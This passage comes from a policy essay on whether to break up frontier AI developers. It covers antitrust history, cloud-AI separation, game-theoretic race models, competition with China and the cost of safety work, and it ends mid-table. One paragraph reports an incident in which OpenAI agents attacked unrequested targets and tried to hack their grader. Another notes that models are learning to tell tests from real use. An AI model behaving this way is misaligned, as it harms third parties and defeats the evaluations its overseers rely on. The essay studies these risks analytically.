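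This ruling could be the most difficult one for a case against an AI lab, because a lab might have a monopoly when the government sues, break the law after that, and still lose the monopoly before the trial. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have so far failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, and that trials against Amazon and Apple are still ahead. Those cases concern online shopping and smartphones, so even a break-up order in one of them might not affect cloud computing or AI models.

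### Inquiries into the AI partnerships

In January 2025 the FTC published a study of the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It found that the cloud companies had received equity and shares of revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. Developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The FTC did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and the power it used to demand information from companies does not require it to suspect an offence. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that month, dissented from part of the report.

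Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden followed up in April 2025 with letters to Google and Anthropic and to Microsoft and OpenAI. They worried that such deals could have the same effect as mergers, according to *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). For example, a cloud company might avoid a merger review by hiring a start-up's best staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the start-up. The senators also objected that some people had sat on the boards of both a cloud company and an AI developer, which they called a blatant violation of antitrust law. They asked for answers within two weeks, but a letter from two senators can't compel a company to reply or sell anything.

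Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships as possible mergers and took no action. In September 2024 it decided that it couldn't review Amazon's deal with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales were too small and the two companies' businesses didn't overlap enough. That November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission also decided, in 2024, that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

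Despite these decisions, Europe does have the power to order a break-up. In some respects British law goes further than American law. After a market investigation, the CMA can order a company to sell assets because the market works badly, even if the company has done nothing illegal. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell three airports, including London's Gatwick, although appeals delayed the last sale until 2013. In 2023 Meta sold another American company, Giphy, a library of animated images, because the CMA had ordered it to. Forcing Microsoft or Google to divide its worldwide AI business would be a much bigger step, and the American government might well resist it.

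The European Commission can order a structural remedy for an abuse of dominance if it is necessary and proportionate. Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, it can also do so after a company breaks the rules at least three times in eight years. The Act covers cloud computing but doesn't list AI models as a separate category. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology and took the preliminary view that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem. The American judge later refused to order such a break-up.

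### What a new law could do

Congress could avoid most of the difficulties of a court case by changing the rules for a whole industry. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes how Congress might separate cloud computing from AI. Under this proposal, a company that rents out servers, or platforms for running software on them, could not also own AI models, AI applications or finished software that depends on those services. Amazon would have to give up either Amazon Web Services or its AI models, and Google and Microsoft would face the same choice.

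The proposal bars the separated companies from sharing staff or board members, who could pass information between them. It sets no minimum company size, because small businesses play little part in the cloud market. An agency would decide which of the hundreds of cloud products belong on each side of the separation, but the duty to separate would apply even if the agency did nothing. Otherwise, a hostile or overworked agency could block the law by never classifying the products.

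Ramzanali excludes private clouds, meaning data centres that a company uses itself and doesn't rent out. Meta could therefore go on building data centres for its own models. The exclusion makes the law easier to enforce but, as Ramzanali acknowledges, leaves some vertical integration in place. It might also encourage Google to close its cloud business to outside customers, since that could perhaps let it comply while keeping both its models and its chips. Anthropic, which rents computing power from Google, would then lose a supplier. Google would be more likely to sell the cloud business, because it is so valuable, but legislators would need to consider the risk of closure before deciding whether to exclude private clouds.

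They would also need to decide how many shares count as ownership. A rule against controlling an AI developer would let Amazon and Google keep their stakes in Anthropic, while a rule against holding any shares would make them sell. Neither version would split up OpenAI or Anthropic, as long as they didn't start renting out servers, so the proposal is no substitute for a horizontal break-up.

Separation by statute has many precedents. Ramzanali recounts how Congress has kept railways out of coal mining and banks out of various other businesses. In 1935 Congress ordered a federal agency to break up sprawling electricity and gas holding companies, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1946. Two more recent bills did not become law. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have stopped large platforms from owning businesses that create a conflict of interest, and a 2023 bill would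 have divided the digital advertising business.

Shareholders would not necessarily lose from a break-up. Ramzanali notes that they would exchange one asset for another, and that some investors have argued for years that the big technology companies would be worth more if split up. An independent Amazon Web Services, for example, might attract customers who dislike buying from a competitor. This reasonably answers the fear that a break-up amounts to confiscation, but it is less convincing for AI, because cloud profits help pay for model training and a separated lab might be unable to replace them.

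### Would an order arrive in time?

A court case can outlast several generations of AI models. The search case began two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time Mehta chose a remedy, chatbots had become one of his main reasons for restraint.

| Case | Government sued | Ruling on the law | Decision on a break-up | Time from suit to that decision | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
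| AT&T | November 1974 | None | Settlement in January 1982; split in January 1984 | 7 years | Closed |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Ordered in June 2000; reversed in June 2001 | 2 years, then 1 more | Closed |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | Refused in September 2025 | 5 years | Both sides appealing |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | April 2025 | Refused in September 2026 | 3½ years | Google appealing |
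| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | None, because Meta won | 5 years to the ruling | FTC appealing |

These figures leave out the investigation before each suit and most of the time spent on appeals. If training costs fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates, matching a given model would cost less than 1% as much after five years. Market shares also move quickly, so a judge could easily divide a company that no longer led the market. Brinkema raised a similar concern when she wrote that AI might disrupt the advertising industry before Google had finished a long break-up.

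Critics reply that monopolists can use such predictions as an excuse. Montoya argues that AI has so far strengthened Google's hold on search, contrary to what Mehta expected. Since Mehta's ruling, Google's parent company has gained about $1.3 trillion in market value, according to ABC News. Much of that gain may reflect success in AI rather than relief that Google kept Chrome, but it suggests that investors don't expect AI rivals to ruin Google. The delay is therefore a stronger argument against splitting a lab than against separating it from its parent.

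Legislation can be faster once it passes. In April 2024 Congress told ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law nine months later, but the president repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the deal didn't close until January 2026. Separating cloud computing from AI would involve much larger businesses, and Ramzanali's plan would need a majority in Congress first.

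### Can safety be a ground for a break-up?

Under existing antitrust law, a court probably couldn't break up a lab on the ground that its models were dangerous. The government has to prove harm to competition, and a reckless company with many rivals may not cause any. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the use of safety to justify limiting competition. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow judges to decide that competition itself is bad. The ruling is also relevant to agreements between labs to slow down.

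Safety might still enter a case indirectly. Antitrust law protects quality as well as price, so the government could argue that a monopolist had spent less on safety because its customers had nowhere else to go. It would need evidence that customers value safety and would have switched to a safer product. This argument might work for the reliability of a medical model, because a hospital could compare suppliers. It would work less well for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

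A court can also consider safety when it designs a remedy, once the government has won on other grounds. In the search case, companies that want Google's data must meet security standards and pose no risk to national security. A judge could attach similar conditions to the transfer of a trained model, or refuse to give copies to two successors if one couldn't protect its copy from theft. But national security arguments don't always stop a break-up. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the AT&T case because the armed forces relied on a unified telephone network, and the break-up still went ahead.

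A legislature can order a break-up on safety grounds alone. The TikTok law rested on national security and required no proof of a monopoly. Congress could likewise separate cloud companies from AI labs if it believed the cloud companies were pushing labs to release models too early, though it would be wise to write a general rule, because the Constitution forbids laws that punish a named company without a trial. Ramzanali's reasons for separation include conflicts of interest, concentrated power and the resilience of the cloud, but not the behaviour of the models that run on it. Supporters of a break-up on safety grounds would have to make that case themselves, starting with evidence that smaller or more independent developers would act more carefully.

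## Would more and smaller developers race harder?

The main safety objection to a break-up is that it would add a competitor to a race that is already too fast. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it may shorten its safety tests or release a model early, and every extra rival makes such rushing more likely. The objection applies mainly to a horizontal break-up, and to a lab spin-off if Google then builds another lab. Vertical separation and forced share sales could affect the race only by changing how much money developers have and who puts pressure on them.

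Researchers have built several mathematical models of this race. Most support the objection, but the effect of adding one developer is often small. Some assume that a new developer brings its own money and compute, whereas a break-up would divide what one company already has.

### Racing to the Precipice

Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses how careful to be, from *s* = 0 (no precautions) to *s* = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

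A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by taking less care over safety, but when *µ* is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

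Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Lower safety also makes disaster slightly more likely, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* among *n* teams. The expected loss is therefore *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

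More teams means less safety. A team's gain from cutting corners doesn't depend on the number of teams, but its expected loss falls as that number grows, because its AI is less likely to be the one that matters. Doubling the hostility has the same effect as doubling the number of teams.

The table below applies the formulas to a race with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1. These values are illustrations and not forecasts.

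| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

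More teams don't always make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, hostility is moderate (*e* = 0.5) and skill matters a great deal (*µ* = 5), the risk is 3% with two teams but about 1.3% with four or five. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one is very capable, and such a team can win without taking risks.

A break-up probably wouldn't bring this benefit, because it divides an existing team rather than adding a new one that might turn out to be exceptional. Armstrong and colleagues briefly consider dividing teams but would rather encourage them to merge. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and it would also require some way to make the divided teams forget each other's capabilities. Two halves of OpenAI would start with the same models and know each other's staff and plans, so they would be in the most dangerous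 column of the table.

Their model also suggests a small drawback to forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. Google gains something when Anthropic succeeds, which lowers *e* between them, and a sale would remove that shared interest. But the stake is too small to reduce the rivalry much.

### How much does one more developer matter?

Another illustration, a simpler contest, shows how the effect changes with the number of competitors. Suppose *n* equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*, such as leadership of the AI market. Each spends money on speed, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends *x* when everyone together spends *X* expects a profit of *Vx*/*X* − *x*. It keeps spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Equal firms spend the same amount, so *X* = *nx*.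 Each therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Number of firms | Each spends | Total spending on the race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25*V* | 0.5*V* |
| 3 | 0.22*V* | 0.67*V* |
| 4 | 0.19*V* | 0.75*V* |
| 5 | 0.16*V* | 0.8*V* |
| 6 | 0.14*V* | 0.83*V* |

In this model, a monopolist spends nothing on racing because it has nobody to beat, although a real one would still pay for research that made its product worth more. Splitting it in two raises total spending on racing from zero to half the value of the prize, or 0.5*V*. Splitting one of four developers raises the total by only about 7%, from 0.75*V* to 0.8*V*. The United States has roughly four leading developers now, so the objection seems fairly weak against splitting one of them, though it would be much stronger against splitting a future monopolist. This is awkward for supporters of a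 horizontal break-up, because courts would be most willing to divide a monopolist.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model that gives a similar pattern. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to use to make models more capable. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Taking longer lets more safety knowledge build up before models become very powerful.

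| Number of labs in Gan's model | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and that share shrinks as more labs join. Each new lab also adds a rival that the others can beat to the prize. With four labs, research reaches the highest level the model allows, so adding a fifth does not increase it.

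The 75% figure for three labs is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The differences between the rows are more useful than the percentages, but they also depend on an assumption, that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. When Gan instead held the danger from each lab fixed, research shares could fall as labs joined, but the total risk still rose in every case from one lab to five.

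The advantage of being first matters at least as much as the number of labs. In the three-lab version of Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If Gan halves how much the prize depends on timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%, slightly below the figure for two labs. So a policy that made being first less valuable could improve safety as much as removing a competitor.

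In some models, companies can hold back without any government rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the leading company's technology gets ahead of it, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may advance to a certain point and then pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can occur.

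Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies, so it doesn't cover the effect of adding a third. But it shows that a few selfish rivals may restrain themselves if they expect a disaster to ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and can't react to one another. Frontier developers release several models a year, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of repeated choices is more realistic.

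### Is it so valuable to be first?

All these results depend on a large reward for being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, doubted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that such a reward always exists. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they often do better in the end. AI development may also have no endpoint, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead rather than to reach one decisive invention.

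The recent market somewhat supports those doubts, since the lead has changed hands and cheaper models soon catch up. But the reward for leading could be growing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If the lab with the best model can improve it fastest, a short lead could become a long one, which would make the race objection considerably stronger.

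Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. Five conditions make such a race easier to avoid: companies trust each other; they gain a lot if everyone is careful; a careful company loses little if others are careless; a careless company gains little if others are careful; and everyone loses a lot if all are careless.

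Splitting a company could weaken some of these conditions. If one developer had a clear lead, it could delay a release without losing first place, and dividing it into two equal halves would remove that margin. Askell and colleagues cite work on continuing races in which a leader with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. No developer currently seems to have a lead large enough for this to matter much.

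They also ask why drug companies don't usually race to the bottom, even though they also benefit from being first to market. Their most plausible answer is that drug companies lose money over safety failures, through regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. Those pressures are weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people other than the buyers. A large enough disaster would also cost more than the developer or its insurer could pay. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly when safety rules are weak, so a break-up that would be harmful in an unregulated industry could be fairly harmless in a well-regulated one.

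### Smaller budgets

Supporters of a break-up can reply that it would also make each company poorer. This is a reasonable criticism of Gan's model, because the model assumes that every added lab brings a full supply of compute, while dividing OpenAI would not create any new chips.

Suppose a court splits one of the four firms in the contest example. Each half would like to spend more than half of what the original firm spent, since the prize is as large as before, but neither has the money. The other three firms have no reason to change their spending, so the total stays at 0.75*V*. How much a split speeds up the race therefore depends on how much more money the successors can raise. They could probably raise quite a lot at the moment, judging by Anthropic's stock-market listing. In a weaker market, the two halves together might struggle to pay for one frontier model.

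Vipra and Korinek say competition may push developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety research, so they would prefer a monopoly held by a responsible developer to a breakneck race. But they also say concentration may speed up progress, because a few companies with monopoly profits can afford larger training runs and press chip suppliers and researchers to accept worse terms. More capable models can do more damage, so a break-up that reduced the largest training runs might improve safety.

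Vipra and Korinek would break up companies only if other attempts to keep the market open had failed. Even then, they suggest dividing companies by function, as happened to AT&T, rather than into competing labs. For example, a government could stop investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or search, or forbid companies that do certain kinds of AI research from using it commercially. Most of these measures wouldn't increase the number of developers. They also worry that investments by Google and Microsoft could weaken the safety priorities of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is an argument for unwinding those investments.

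A lab with a smaller budget may cut safety spending first, so it isn't necessarily safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if the same total resources are spread across more companies, more goes to speed and less to safety, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. This is closer to a horizontal break-up than Gan's model is, and it still supports the objection.

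Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Extra resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety changes once the number of companies passes the critical number. When there are few companies, more money may make them safer, because they can pay for safety work as well as speed. Taking resources away from a few large labs could therefore make them less safe. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers suggest that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support them, which is nearly the reverse of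 a break-up. They also see value in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which would add a developer that doesn't need to win the race.

An experiment with human players gives another reason to worry about weaker labs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If a lab were divided, its successors might both fall behind the undivided labs. An independent DeepMind could also fall behind without Google's money. But a company has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, so a game between individuals is only weak evidence about its behaviour.

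### Does every lab add its own risk?

More labs may also mean more places where something can go wrong, even if none of them races harder. Suppose each of five labs has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If a split creates a sixth lab and each lab's chance is still 2%, the overall risk rises to 11.4%. To keep it at 9.6%, each lab's chance would have to fall to about 1.67%.

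That condition is hard to meet, because four of the six labs weren't involved in the split and have no obvious reason to become safer. If their chance stays at 2%, each successor's chance must fall to about 1%. This is plausible if the danger comes mainly from the size of the training runs or the number of users, since each successor would start with about half of both. It is less plausible if the danger comes from a mistake that any lab can make, such as failing to protect a model from theft, because thieves would have two targets if both successors held a copy.

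The risks are also unlikely to be independent. If all the labs used the same methods and would fail for exactly the same reason, the chance of a disaster would be 2% with either five or six labs. If half of each lab's risk came from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the overall risk would be about 5.9% with five labs and 6.8% with six, so the breakup would add 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.8.

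Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This suggests that labs share some weaknesses, though it doesn't show that they would fail at the same time. If one lab has an accident first, the others may learn from it and avoid a worse one.

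Shared weaknesses can also make the race worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product immediately or test it first. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. In the model, the more likely the two products are to share the same faults, the more likely the firms are to release too early. A firm gains most from being first when both products are safe, because an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. If the products are very similar, a firm with a safe one can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more to gain from releasing first.

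Firms may also wait instead of racing if tests reveal little and their products share the same faults, because each can learn what goes wrong from another firm's release. Choi and colleagues count this delay as a loss, since the firms together would earn more by releasing early. The delay might still be good for safety if a failure would do great harm to the public.

After a horizontal break-up, both successors would start with copies of the same model. Their combined risk would therefore be lower than if their risks were independent, but they might also be especially eager to release first because their models were so similar. As the models diverged, the pressure to release early might ease, but there would be more separate ways to fail.

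Labs can also increase one another's risk. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used the published files of Meta's Llama model to design attacks that got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. One careless release could therefore weaken the precautions of careful labs. Adding a sixth lab might then raise the chance of failure at the other five, in which case the 11.4% figure would be too low.

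### Can labs compete on safety?

Competition could make labs safer if employees and customers preferred the careful ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a race to the top. Amodei writes that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

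Researchers who dislike a lab's safety record can put pressure on it by leaving, but only if they have somewhere else to work. A break-up could increase this pressure by creating another employer, though a fifth or sixth leading lab would probably add little because several already compete for the same people. Spinning off DeepMind might do more if its leaders wanted stricter safety practices than Google allows.

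Amodei's account is useful evidence about hiring, but Anthropic benefits from its reputation for safety, and he doesn't measure the effect. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is very real. He writes that the race to the top works best when the careful company is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up everyone else. By September 2026 he thought labs needed to limit how quickly they improved their models, so even he didn't expect competition on safety to be enough.

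Recruits can also judge a lab only by what they can see. A lab may become known for publishing safety research while shortening its private tests. Customers can't see those tests either, and they have less reason than recruits to care about harm to strangers.

The labs' conduct suggests that rivals put pressure on one another. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could weaken its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm didn't rise meaningfully. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would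 help little if its competitors carried on.

OpenAI's clause is especially relevant to a break-up because another company's conduct can trigger it. One reckless developer may lead several others to lower their standards, and each additional developer raises the chance that at least one is reckless. This effect could matter even when total spending on the race hardly changes.

The other changes are harder to interpret. The Daily Perspective's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), an article from a news site that has since closed, attributes a general retreat from safety promises to competition. It also says that federal policy shifted from safety under President Biden to competition under President Trump, which may have encouraged the same retreat. There was no comparable group of labs without close rivals, so we can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of federal policy.

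Gan also reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026, under which each company is supposed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, labs that have to devote more compute to safety respond by racing faster. But raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute still lowers the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 54%, so the promises could be worth having if companies keep them.

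Some critics think that concentration is itself a cause of the rush. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that a few large companies expect the best general-purpose model to capture most of the market, which gives them a reason to test too little and understate risks. They propose a system that sends each request to the most suitable of many specialised models. Several of them work for Martian, which builds such routing systems, and they don't show that it would end the race. But their argument identifies a weakness in the case against a break-up, because four companies competing for the whole market may race harder than ten with secure positions in different parts of it. An ordinary horizontal break-up wouldn't produce that arrangement, since each of the new companies would still be trying to build the best general-purpose model.

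### What about China?

Opponents also fear that a break-up would slow American companies while Chinese labs, which the order couldn't reach, kept going. A smaller American lead would leave less time for caution. Anthropic argues more broadly for preserving the lead by comparing two scenarios for 2028, one with democracies far ahead and one with China close to the frontier. It recommends tighter controls on China's access to compute and action against Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models. The concern could still be right even though Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

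The American advantage in compute is very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection, Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Half of Colossus 2 would therefore still be about seven times as large as Horinger. The comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese labs can use others, but it suggests that a divided American lab could still have far more compute than its Chinese competitors.

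The gap is unlikely to close soon, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times, so Huawei's total output of computing power would rise only from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 1%. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

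A lead in compute doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample and American ones released 68. These counts don't measure quality, and the sample includes many models behind the handful at the very front. Still, Chinese labs are clearly producing competitive models with much less compute. If they are only some months behind, a long and disruptive break-up could erase most of an American lab's lead over them.

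Breaking up a leading developer wouldn't necessarily end the United States' lead in AI, because that lead depends on the best American lab. Splitting OpenAI, for example, would leave Anthropic and Google intact. Separating every cloud company from its AI models would put the lead at greater risk, because it would disrupt several leading developers at once. Making Amazon and Google sell their shares in Anthropic would do the least damage.

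The lead also helps safety only if American labs use it to be careful. In Gan's model, a common speed limit that delays three labs by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A year's lead over China could make such a delay acceptable, but without an agreement or a law, the labs might spend that year racing each other. So whether a break-up would make an agreement harder to reach matters at least as much as its effect on the lead.

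Slower American releases might also slow Chinese labs. The newsletter essay *America First* speculates that foreign labs depend heavily on what American companies release, for example by training on the outputs of their models. If so, American labs could delay their releases together and still stay ahead. Nobody seems to have measured how much Chinese models' progress depends on American ones. A break-up that led two successors to release their models sooner would instead give Chinese labs more to copy.

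Supporters of strong antitrust enforcement reply that competition makes a country more resilient. Lina Khan argued in a 2024 speech that the United States had stayed ahead in technology by choosing competition over protected national champions, and cited Boeing's troubles as a warning. A country with several labs doesn't depend on one company's security or judgement. Vipra and Korinek also describe how a fault in one widely used model can spread to businesses throughout the economy.

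This is a good argument against letting one company control frontier AI, but a weaker one for splitting a company now. The United States already has several independent developers, and the two halves of a divided lab would start with the same model and the same faults. Resilience would improve only if both halves survived long enough to develop different technology.

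## Could smaller developers do safety work, and could they be supervised?

The race models mainly concern whether a developer wants to be careful, but a developer that does also needs people who can find out whether a model is dangerous, compute to run their tests, and enough money to wait for the results. A horizontal break-up divides these resources. It also gives the government more companies to supervise and gives customers more suppliers.

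### The fixed costs of safety

Many safety costs depend on how capable a model is and very little on how many people use it. Before release, a developer tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests cost about as much for a model with a million users as for one with a hundred million. The number of users also makes little difference to the cost of protecting the model's files from foreign intelligence services, or to the cost of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

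Emergency cover, for example, would take more staff after a breakup. The company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of safety practices, includes a question about round-the-clock duty rosters. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If a court split the company in two, each half would need its own roster, and the minimum would rise to 8.4 people in total.

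Other costs grow with use. OpenAI told the institute that it uses one of its most capable models, set to maximum effort, to review the work of its internal coding agents. A company with half as many agents would need roughly half as much of this monitoring.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, including $600 million on fixed safety work and another 4% of the budget on monitoring. These figures are invented to illustrate how a split changes the burden.

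| | One developer | Each half | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Fixed safety work | $600 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| Monitoring | $400 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| All safety work | $1 billion | $800 million | $1.6 billion |
| Share of budget | 10% | 16% | 16% |

If a developer spends a fixed amount *F* on safety work and a share *v* of its budget *B* on monitoring, safety takes up *F*/*B* + *v* of the budget. Halving *B* doubles *F*/*B* but doesn't change *v*.

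If each half kept safety at 10% of its budget, it would have $500 million. After paying for monitoring, it would have $300 million left for work that costs $600 million, so it would have to drop some tests or do them less thoroughly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that testers who try to make a model misbehave often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. They also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reliable testing harder. The fixed costs are therefore probably rising.

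But the halves of a leading lab would still be very large. In the example, each half would return to 10% once its budget doubled, if its fixed costs stayed the same. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. Half of that company could pay for its own duty roster, and probably for most other things that a split would duplicate.

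A breakup would divide a developer's safety experts between its successors, and experts are hard to duplicate. OpenAI lists eight areas of safety research, including interpretability and tests for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. If six people worked in one of these areas, two teams of three might not be able to do the same work. If one person understood a particular test best, only one successor would get that person. Both companies could hire, but they would compete with every other lab for people from the same small field. A second team would still help somewhat, because it could check the first team's results.

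The successors could also share some costs. If an outside body did half of the fixed work for both companies in the example, each would pay $150 million towards that work and $300 million for the half it still did itself. Safety would then take 13% of each company's budget instead of 16%. OpenAI's non-profit foundation already plans to pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The money is part of at least $1 billion that the foundation promised in March 2026 to invest within a year. Tests of dangerous capabilities would be fairly easy to share, but each company would still have to guard its own models and respond to its own emergencies.

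### Does size predict safety practice?

The best recent comparison is the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

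| Company | Ownership | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance | Returned survey |
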